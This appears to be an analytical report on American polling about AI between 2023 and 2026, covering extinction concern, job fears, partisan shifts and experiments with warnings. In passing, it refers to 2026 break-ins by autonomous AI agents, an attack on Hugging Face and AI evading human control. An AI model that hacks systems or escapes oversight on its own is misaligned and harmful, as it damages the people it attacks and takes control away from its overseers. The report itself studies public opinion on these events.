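The large change on the first question came before the disclosures. Part of it came from people forming an opinion, since the share without one fell from 18% in April 2025 to 11% in March 2026. Among those with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62% over the same period and was 61% in September 2026.

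The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points, including the design effect. If the September poll had the same design effect, its margin was about 3.6 points, and the margin for the change between the polls was about 5. The measured 2-point fall is therefore consistent with a true change anywhere from a 7-point fall to a 3-point rise. The break-ins and warnings almost certainly didn't raise this figure by 5 points or more.

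The question asks about "day-to-day" life, so the result shows that people's expectations for their own lives held steady, but not whether they became more afraid of a catastrophe. Someone could be alarmed by agents attacking a technology company and still expect AI to affect their own daily life as before.

The earlier rise seems to have more to do with jobs than with how well AI works. The share expecting fewer job opportunities grew by 14 points between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who trusted AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever barely changed, from 75% to 76%. In both polls, 21% said AI affected their daily life a lot. The share who had used AI to research a topic grew from 37% to 51%, so pessimism again rose along with use.

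People who said they knew more about AI were apparently both more concerned and more excited about it. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In the same two groups, 44% and 12% were at least somewhat excited about it.

PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported in mid-September that Americans had become more concerned about AI's effect on the environment over the past year, according to polling by the Associated Press and NORC. This concern had nothing to do with agents escaping control, so the public was generally souring on AI for several reasons at once.

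### The survival question seems to be new

Quinnipiac's earlier polls have no figure to compare with the 73% who were concerned about human survival. The question isn't among those Quinnipiac repeated between 2025 and March 2026. Its September release compares the daily-life result with March but gives no earlier figure for survival.

The closest earlier question is from May 2023, when 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. That 54% isn't directly comparable with the 73% in 2026, because the questions differed. In 2023 people had to weigh the threat against the help, so someone who expected AI to be mostly useful but was still uneasy would probably have said "help". In 2026 the same person could answer "somewhat concerned". The 2026 question was also only about whether future AI systems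 "could potentially" threaten survival, a weaker claim than "will".

Another Quinnipiac question gives a better idea of what the survival question might have found before the summer. In March, the pollster asked how concerned people were about AI in general, using the same four answers:

| | AI in general, March 2026 | Threat to human survival, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very concerned | 38% | 38% |
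| Somewhat concerned | 42% | 35% |
| Not so concerned | 10% | 14% |
| Not concerned at all | 8% | 11% |

Four in five Americans were already concerned about AI in March, and the share who were "very concerned" then equaled the share very concerned about survival in September. The 73% could be almost entirely people who had worried about AI for months, or it could include many who had worried only about jobs or schools in March and came to fear for human survival over the summer. Without a spring figure for concern about survival, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

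Concern can reach the seventies without break-ins. In December 2025, YouGov found 75% of Britons concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. In America, YouGov found 45% concerned about AI ending the human race in spring 2026, 28 points below Quinnipiac's figure. But 18% chose YouGov's "not sure" option, while only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Excluding those people shrinks the gap to about 20 points. The rest could come from Quinnipiac's milder wording, from its use of live interviewers (its method in March) or from a real change since spring.

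### Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast

AP-NORC's finding that 64% consider AI's development too fast has no earlier AP-NORC figure beside it either. Other pollsters had asked similar questions in the months before the July disclosure:

| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | 17 to 23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
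| Economist/YouGov | 9 to 11 May 2026 | 71% | – | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The overall share of Americans who said AI was advancing "too fast" was about the same in February and September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that another 16% chose "not sure" in February, while the three answers in AP-NORC's September poll add up to 99%. Among people who took a position, 75% said "too fast" in Pew's poll and 65% did in AP-NORC's. The lower figure doesn't show that people became less worried, because those with no firm view may pick "about right" when a pollster doesn't offer "not sure".

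Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was (YouGov, 2026). Pointer reports that the figures in the AP-NORC poll were 76% and 54%. The gap was 5 points in the first poll and 22 in the second, mostly because the Republican figure was 12 points lower.

The missing "not sure" option can't explain that drop, because removing it could only have raised the "too fast" share or left it the same. Only around 5% of Republicans in the YouGov poll can have been unsure, since about 28% said the pace was about right. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the drop, since the margin of error for the change is about 7 points if YouGov interviewed 450 Republicans and AP-NORC 800. Differences in method could explain it, since YouGov polls volunteers while AP-NORC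 uses a random sample, and the two may count different people as Republicans.

If the change is real, its timing fits Trump's opposition in September to a slowdown, which gave Republicans a reason to see the pace of AI development as a partisan issue. The CBS poll makes this less certain, because it found little partisanship in views of AI a week earlier.

In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of people under 30 said AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those 60 and over. Pew and Gallup found the same age pattern before the summer.

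### Harm by people and harm by agents

After two months of news about AI agents acting on their own, Americans were still more worried about what people would do with AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Another 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

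Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, described Americans as "much more worried" about harm by people. But the question only measured how many people put one danger ahead of the other, so the 52% would include someone who was terrified of both and found human misuse slightly worse. The share of Americans who fear autonomous agents must be considerably higher than 33% if, as CBS found, most people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm others.

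One could even see 33% as high, since the idea of software attacking humanity without anyone telling it to was fairly remote from most people's experience until that summer, while fraud, fake videos and military uses of AI had been in the news for years. Quinnipiac has no earlier figure, so it is unclear whether the share grew.

An October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post suggests that Americans distinguished between the risks of hacking and extinction. In the poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, including majorities in every party and age group. That was the highest share for any danger that The Pulse of NH reported from the poll. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction, so at least 40% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems but not of AI ending humanity. AI agents had already hacked real systems by then, so rating that risk as high required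 no speculation.

### What people made of the companies' warnings

In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. About a quarter chose neither explanation.

Less than two weeks later, Quinnipiac found that 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none, including 45% who had none. If both polls represent the same public, at least a quarter of Americans thought the leaders meant their warnings but didn't trust them. These views are compatible, because people may be alarmed by leaders who are building a technology they describe as possibly fatal.

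While 63% saw at least a moderate risk, only about 50% believed the warnings were sincere, so at least 13% saw the risk without being convinced that the industry's leaders did. People were suspicious of the companies even before the September warnings. In the May CBS poll, large majorities thought that AI companies encourage the use of AI in order to gain more power for themselves and to replace human workers.

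The polls can't show how much the warnings themselves raised concern. That would take an experiment in which only some respondents read a company leader's statement before the extinction question.

### Support for safety standards

In September, Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. On a question with no stated trade-off, 91% said it was important for the country to establish "guardrails" for AI, including 74% who called it very important.

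Among people who took a side, support was about 90% in both Quinnipiac's poll and Gallup's 2025 survey. Quinnipiac found 86% in favor, with about 5% giving no opinion, while 80% chose safety rules over speed in Gallup's survey and 11% were unsure. The questions differ too much to form a trend, but the similar results suggest that the summer's events changed overall support little. When support is already that high, even a serious incident can hardly raise it, though it may make supporters feel more strongly.

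More people supported slowing or stopping AI development than said it was moving too fast. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% chose slowing development or stopping it until the systems' safety could be evaluated. In an AP-NORC poll taken on almost the same days, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Some people seem to accept the current pace when pollsters offer "about right" as an answer, but prefer a slower one when offered that as a policy.

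### October and the midterm elections

Worry about AI persisted in the weeks after the accord. In the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll, which used a probability panel, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Among people under 30, 65% said it was bad, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether AI was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally.

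Republicans were the least worried about extinction in that poll, as they were about the pace of AI in AP-NORC's. Only 24% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34% of independents and 40% of Democrats. In Politico's mid-September poll, 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters had said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so. The partisan gap was 9 points in Politico's poll and 16 in the later one. The two polls defined the groups differently and offered different answer choices, so the wider gap is at most a hint that Republicans' fears faded faster.

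Opposition to more powerful systems was still widespread just before the midterm elections of 3 November. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on 30 October that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (systems that outperform people at nearly everything). In the AP Voter Poll at the midterms, about six in ten voters thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it, close to the 57% of adults in the ABC poll.

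These results show that negative views of AI lasted at least seven weeks after the company heads' warnings. They don't show whether fear of extinction lasted as long, since the voter poll's question was about society in general. A partial decline from a September peak could also have gone unnoticed, because no pollster is known to have asked the same question in both September and November.

Few of those voters called AI crucial to their choice. The AP-NORC poll adds to the evidence that many people see little difference between the parties on the issue. It found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own party would handle AI better, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

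## Whether opinion followed releases, attention or incidents

American opinion on AI did not rise and fall with the best-known model releases. The largest rise in YouGov's series on extinction, from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, came after the release of DeepSeek R1 and before that of GPT-5. The public warnings of 2023 fit that year's jump in concern at least as well as the releases do. Fear of job losses best fits the more negative opinion of 2025 and early 2026, and partisan sorting helps explain why Pew's total stayed flat throughout. The evidence for each explanation is suggestive at best, because there are few polls and the possible causes overlap.

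### The series side by side

The table sets each series beside the main events of three periods. A dash means that the pollster has no comparable waves.

| | 2023 to late 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main launches | GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 | DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra |
| Main warnings and incidents | Open letter and extinction statement (spring 2023) | The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September) | Break-ins by AI agents (July), company heads' calls for a slowdown (September) |
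| YouGov, extinction concern | Fell | Rose | Level to spring |
| YouGov, AI bad for society | – | Rose | Level to spring |
| Pew, more concerned than excited | Jumped by summer 2023, then level | Level | Level to June |
| Gallup, more harm than good | Fell | Level | Rose by May |
| Quinnipiac, more harm in daily life | – | Rose between April 2025 and March 2026 | Level from March to September |
| AI Policy Institute, repeated questions | Fell | – | – |
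| Ipsos, nervous about AI (many countries) | Jumped by 2023, then level | Level | – |
| Support for regulation, several pollsters | Level | Level | Level or rising |

Whole years are a coarse test, because a launch can come before or after that year's poll. A stricter one is to match each change in a series to the launches between the two waves:

| Series and interval | Change in points | Best-known launches in between |
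| --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, April to November 2023 | −3 | None |
| YouGov, November 2023 to December 2024 | −7 | GPT-4o, o1 |
| YouGov, December 2024 to March 2025 | +1 | DeepSeek R1 |
| YouGov, March to June 2025 | +6 | None |
| YouGov, June 2025 to spring 2026 | +2 | GPT-5 |
| Gallup, May 2023 to May 2024 | −9 | None |
| Gallup, May 2024 to May 2025 | 0 | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek R1 |
| Gallup, May 2025 to May 2026 | +8 | GPT-5, Claude Mythos Preview |
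| Pew, December 2022 to August 2023 | +14 | GPT-4 |
| Pew, August 2023 to August 2024 | −1 | GPT-4o |
| Pew, August 2024 to June 2025 | −1 | o1, DeepSeek R1 |
| Pew, June 2025 to June 2026 | +2 | GPT-5, Claude Mythos Preview |

Opinion moved by an average of 6 points, up or down, in the three intervals without a launch and by 4 points in the nine with at least one. The difference means little because the intervals are so few and vary so much in length. But if big launches drove opinion, it should have moved more in the intervals with launches.

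The result depends on which launches count. Companies released other models in the "empty" intervals, including Anthropic's Claude 3 and Claude 4, and this table can't rule out that Claude 4 alarmed the public in spring 2025. But a less famous model seems unlikely to have moved opinion more than GPT-5 did.

### How much attention each release drew

If the public got used to releases, each new one should also have drawn less attention. This was partly true in 2024 and 2025. It was less true of attention to AI as a whole, since people kept hearing more about AI until at least 2025.

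Attention to AI was already high at the start of this period because of ChatGPT's release. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that interest in AI on the platform rose sharply after the release, to its highest level in three years. Some of the rise coincided with a surge in posts about cryptocurrency, so it partly reflects hype rather than thought about AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of articles mentioning AI in a database of 187 Swiss news outlets roughly tripled during the boom.

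For later models, the best available measure is the number of Reddit posts before and after each release. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) gives these counts (GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's update to GPT-5):

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change | Change in % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2,264 | 3,879 | +1,615 | +71% |
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | +1,518 | +20% |
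| GPT-5.1 | 5,149 | 4,909 | −240 | −5% |

The percentage increase in posts about AI shrank with each release, as would be expected if people were getting used to them. But GPT-5 added almost as many posts as GPT-4o had. The percentage fell mainly because people were already posting more than three times as much about AI before GPT-5 as before GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was a minor update, so the lack of a rise after it is weak evidence of habituation. The comparison also assumes that the periods before and after each release were equally long.

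The posts were mostly about the product. After GPT-4o, the five topics that gained most were unmet expectations, new uses, emotional engagement with the chatbot, price and usage limits, and access. After GPT-5, the share of posts complaining that performance had declined rose by 9 percentage points. People can closely follow every product launch without becoming more or less afraid of AI.

*Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) found that neutral posts on the Chinese platform Weibo became less common after GPT-4's release and that the word "safe" appeared more often. People might have used the word because they were worried or because they were repeating OpenAI's claims about the model.

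Pew's surveys measure attention among the whole public. Gottfried and colleagues report the share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI:

| 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | 33% | 40% | 47% | 48% |

The share of people who had heard a lot about AI grew by 7 points a year and then stopped growing. The halt is less certain than the earlier growth because Pew removed a short introduction to the question in 2026. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots kept growing, from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026.

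These figures cover everything people have heard so far, so they are a poor measure of interest in any one launch. Someone who read a lot about ChatGPT in 2023 and nothing since could still answer "a lot". But concern doesn't simply rise with awareness. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who had heard a lot rose by 14 points, while the share more concerned than excited went from 52% to 50%.

Public attention to AI seems to have eased in the spring of 2026. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of adults who had heard "a great deal" about AI fell from 27% in February and March to 23% in June and July, even though Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in between. The fall is close to the margin of error, but a rise is unlikely.

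The pattern changed in the summer and autumn of 2026, when attention went to break-ins and warnings from company heads, and AI became a campaign topic. The Los Angeles Times described the danger of AI evading human control as once science fiction but now a "more pressing concern", and noted that data centres featured prominently in major political races. No count of posts or articles for this period is comparable with the Reddit figures, so it is unclear how far attention exceeded that of 2023. It is also unclear how much of the attention GPT-6 Astra drew as a product, because it was released in the same weeks as the warnings.

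### Surveys taken close to a release

A few surveys happened to be in the field around a launch. They found little immediate movement.

Pew's December 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT came out and found concern only one percentage point higher than a year earlier, so even the most famous release of the period didn't alarm the public at once.

The second is a YouGov survey of 8 to 11 August 2025, which started the day after OpenAI released GPT-5. It found that 45% expected AI's effects on society to be negative, compared with 47% at the end of June. The margin of error for that change is about 5 points with a design effect of 1.5, so GPT-5 could have raised the figure by 3 points at most. People who don't follow technology may not have heard about the model within four days, but the figure was 46% the next spring, so there was no delayed jump either.

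The third is the most informative, because it interviewed the same people twice. Of the 1,320 adults in Annenberg's June and July wave, 1,241 had also answered in February and March. This makes it possible to measure how individuals changed:

| | February to March 2026 | June to July 2026 | Average change within individuals (95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 42% | 39% | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
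| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |

Views of AI in general hardly changed over a spring with several model releases. Over the same months, opposition to data centres rose by 12 points among the same people, in both parties and every age group. This suggests that people's views could change and that the questions could detect it. People responded to a dispute about their own area, with visible effects on land, water and electricity bills, rather than to a new model.

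Annenberg interviewed half of its summer sample from 16 to 28 June and the other half from 7 to 19 July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face. Comparing the halves is a weak test for an early reaction to the attack, because most of the July interviews came before it was widely known and, with about 660 people in each half, the margin of error for a difference is about 7 points.

### Habituation to releases

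If the public is becoming habituated to AI releases, later releases should move opinion less than earlier ones of similar importance. Pew's series is consistent with this. It rose 14 points in the interval that includes GPT-4's release and has shown no change of more than 2 points since.

Later releases may have drawn a weaker reaction because they were smaller steps, not because the public had become habituated. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were most people's first contact with a program that could hold a conversation, while GPT-4o added speech and o1 was better at mathematics. The 2023 jump also coincided with the open letter and the extinction statement, so nobody knows how large the reaction to GPT-4 alone was, and later reactions have no firm baseline.

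Habituation also can't explain why concern rose in 2025 and 2026. If reactions to launches had only faded, concern would have levelled off or drifted down, as it did in Gallup's and YouGov's series until 2024, but both series then went back up. Habituation may have continued throughout, but something else must have caused the rise.

Swiss data make it more likely that the 2023 jump reflected a change in opinion and not just a change in what people understood AI to be. Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 others in July and August 2023, nearly the same weeks as Pew's survey. Both waves gave respondents the same definition of AI, with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" for making decisions rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans to decide alone rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance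 fell significantly in four of seven scenarios. However, the questions were about everyday decisions rather than extinction, and there were again both releases and warnings in the 17 months between the waves.

### Use of AI and fear for jobs

Another possibility is that opinion responded to AI with a delay, as people began to use it and to see what it might do to their work. The timing is consistent with this. At the end of 2024, YouGov found that 72% were not worried about losing their job or hours to AI, according to MarketingProfs. Expectations about the job market and views of AI's effect on society then became more negative in 2025 and 2026.

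Chatbot use grew over the same years. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) cites Pew's finding that 49% of adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Pew previously asked only people who had heard of chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). The change in who was asked probably has little effect on the comparison, because people who had never heard of chatbots are unlikely to have reported using one.

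But using AI doesn't by itself seem to make people pessimistic. In Annenberg's summer wave, 29% of heavy users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Some of that gap arises because people who dislike AI avoid it. The share who said they had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between the two waves, among largely the same respondents. If some pessimists had stopped using it, that alone would make non-users more negative as a group and users less negative.

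The evidence on jobs is stronger. CBS News found in September 2026 that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that this expectation separated optimists from pessimists better than age or party did. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Opinion on jobs seems to respond to what workers can already see.

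In Annenberg's spring wave, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 worried about losing their job or hours, compared with 29% of those under 30. Yet general views of AI had worsened most among the under-30s in Pew's and Gallup's surveys. Young adults were also the most pessimistic about employment as a whole, with 69% expecting AI to have a negative impact, so they may fear for jobs they don't have yet. Two-thirds of them also expected AI to harm the environment, about twice the share among people 65 and over.

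Job fears explain general pessimism about AI more easily than they explain concern about extinction, because a person can expect AI to eliminate entry-level office work without expecting it to kill everyone. People who come to dislike AI for one reason may express worry about it on every question a pollster asks, so job fears could also account for some of the concern in YouGov's series. That is plausible, but no poll has tested it.

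### Warnings and incidents

Public warnings explain the concern about extinction in 2023 well. The open letter and the extinction statement appeared within ten weeks of each other, and both named the danger YouGov was asking about. If concern was partly a response to them, it should have declined as they left the news, and it did decline between 2023 and late 2024.

YouGov had already recorded the 2025 recovery when the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out that September, so the book can't explain it. Incidents can't explain it either, because the break-ins by AI agents were still a year away.

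The evidence for autumn 2026 is mixed. YouGov described concern as "rising quickly" in its Economist poll of 18 to 21 September. It also linked growing worry in Britain to that week's warnings. Answers to Quinnipiac's question on daily life didn't change between March and September, but that question doesn't measure fear of catastrophe.

In June, a month before the break-ins came to light, editors and analysts at The Argument discussed what could turn a widespread but shallow worry into a political force. They used abortion as an example. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. One participant feared that AI would need "a crisis" to become a political force. The break-ins were a small-scale test of this idea, but measuring their effect would require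 repeating The Argument's question on voters' top two issues.

### Experiments with warnings

Researchers can test whether a warning causes concern by running an experiment in which they decide who sees it, while polls can show only that warnings and concern rose together.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments, with 10,800 people in total, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

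Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they differed in content but not in tone. Everyone then rated several kinds of risk.

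Reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm:

| Outcome after reading about existential threats | February 2024 | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant after correction) |

An effect of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in 100 each moving up one step on the scale while the rest stay where they were. This effect is modest but real, and it came from reading five headlines. In the June study, which used a scale of 1 to 10, the effect was 0.31 and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi also came to think that their capability question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, the same ambiguity that critics saw in YouGov's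 question.

The May and June studies mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the May study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10. This difference was at the edge of statistical significance and did not recur in the June study. Every group in the June study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

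New participants reacted to warnings by about the same amount in June as in February. OpenAI had released GPT-4o between the two studies, and Americans had by then been reading about extinction for more than a year. The public had evidently not stopped responding to warnings altogether. But the studies were only four months apart, and participants gave all their ratings right after reading, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts or whether it weakens as a person reads more warnings.

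Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that nearer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health raise concern more than extinction does. Several of the researchers work for campaign groups with an interest in which message works, but their result fits the 12-point rise in opposition to data centres.

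A survey at Harvard University offers a rough test of whether familiar arguments become less persuasive. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions from Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for 13. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

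Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The change depended on how much they had heard of the argument before:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
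| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The familiar group reacted less to the event, although familiarity was not significantly related to the estimates people gave beforehand. This suggests that the group's smaller reaction was not due to having already raised their estimates and having less room to move. The result is consistent with habituation to an argument, but people who have thought about a subject for longer may also hold firmer views. If the pattern applies to the public, a warning should have moved more people in 2023, when the idea was new to most of them, than in 2026.

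This audience was far from typical, however. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Only half of those who attended are in the results, and 40 people answered before the event but not after it. The change in the expert row comes from two people. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

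### Partisan sorting

A national figure can stay flat when large changes in different groups cancel out. In Pew's surveys since 2023, for example, concern rose 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell 14 among conservative Republicans.

Suppose all liberals and all conservatives had moved that much and everyone else had stayed put. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), liberals were 27% of adults and conservatives 31%. The change in the national total would be

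0.27 × 18 − 0.31 × 14 = 4.9 − 4.3 = +0.6 points

Pew could not distinguish a change of 0.6 points from zero, but in this example more than 9 in every 100 adults would have changed their answer, about 5 towards concern and 4 away from it. The example somewhat overstates the real movement because not all liberals are Democrats and not all conservatives are Republicans.

Sorting can explain Pew's flat line, but the same arithmetic gives a different result for YouGov's extinction question. Concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by only 1 among conservatives, which on its own would raise the national total by about 5 points. For the total to stay flat, the remaining 42% of adults would have had to become about 11 points less concerned.

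Partisan differences were small at first. In a YouGov poll of voters in summer 2023, reported by the radio station WIOD (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Clearer Thinking, a website on reasoning and decision-making, later found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI and that demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation between people. The 8% figure is weaker evidence against a partisan divide than it may seem. Because people within each group differ so much, even a gap of 61% to 44% between two equally large groups explains only about 3% of the variation in answers to a yes-or-no question.

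Liberals and conservatives also differ in how they use AI. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of very liberal people had tried it, compared with 61% of very conservative people, but only 18% of very liberal people used it regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative people. Many liberals seem to have tried AI without becoming regular users. One poll can't show whether this made them more worried or their worry kept them away.

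Part of the partisan divide may have little to do with the dangers of AI itself. According to Common Dreams, the share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment grew from about half in 2025 to two-thirds in 2026, while the share of Republicans was about four in ten. The Los Angeles Times reported that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China. But most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

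Sorting describes who moved and leaves open why. It also can't account for 2023, when concern jumped in both parties at once.

### Why the polls can't settle the cause

Pew has run five survey waves since ChatGPT's release, which gives four changes to explain. Gallup has three changes, and YouGov's series on extinction has five. The four explanations can each act in different months and on different groups, so many combinations of them fit the data equally well. Even the two long-run YouGov trackers that Our World in Data follows, on workers' fear of automation and on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, have only two updates a year.

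The causes also coincided. Pew's 14-point jump in 2023 combines the effects of releases, warnings and political attention, and the published figures would be the same whether GPT-4 added 12 points and the warnings 2, or the reverse. The effects of events in September 2026 can't be separated either.

Surveys taken far apart may also miss these reactions. Suppose a release raises concern by 5 points and half of the remaining effect disappears each month. About 0.6 points would remain after three months and less than 0.1 after six. A yearly poll would show a flat line whether the public had ignored every release since GPT-4 or been briefly alarmed by each.
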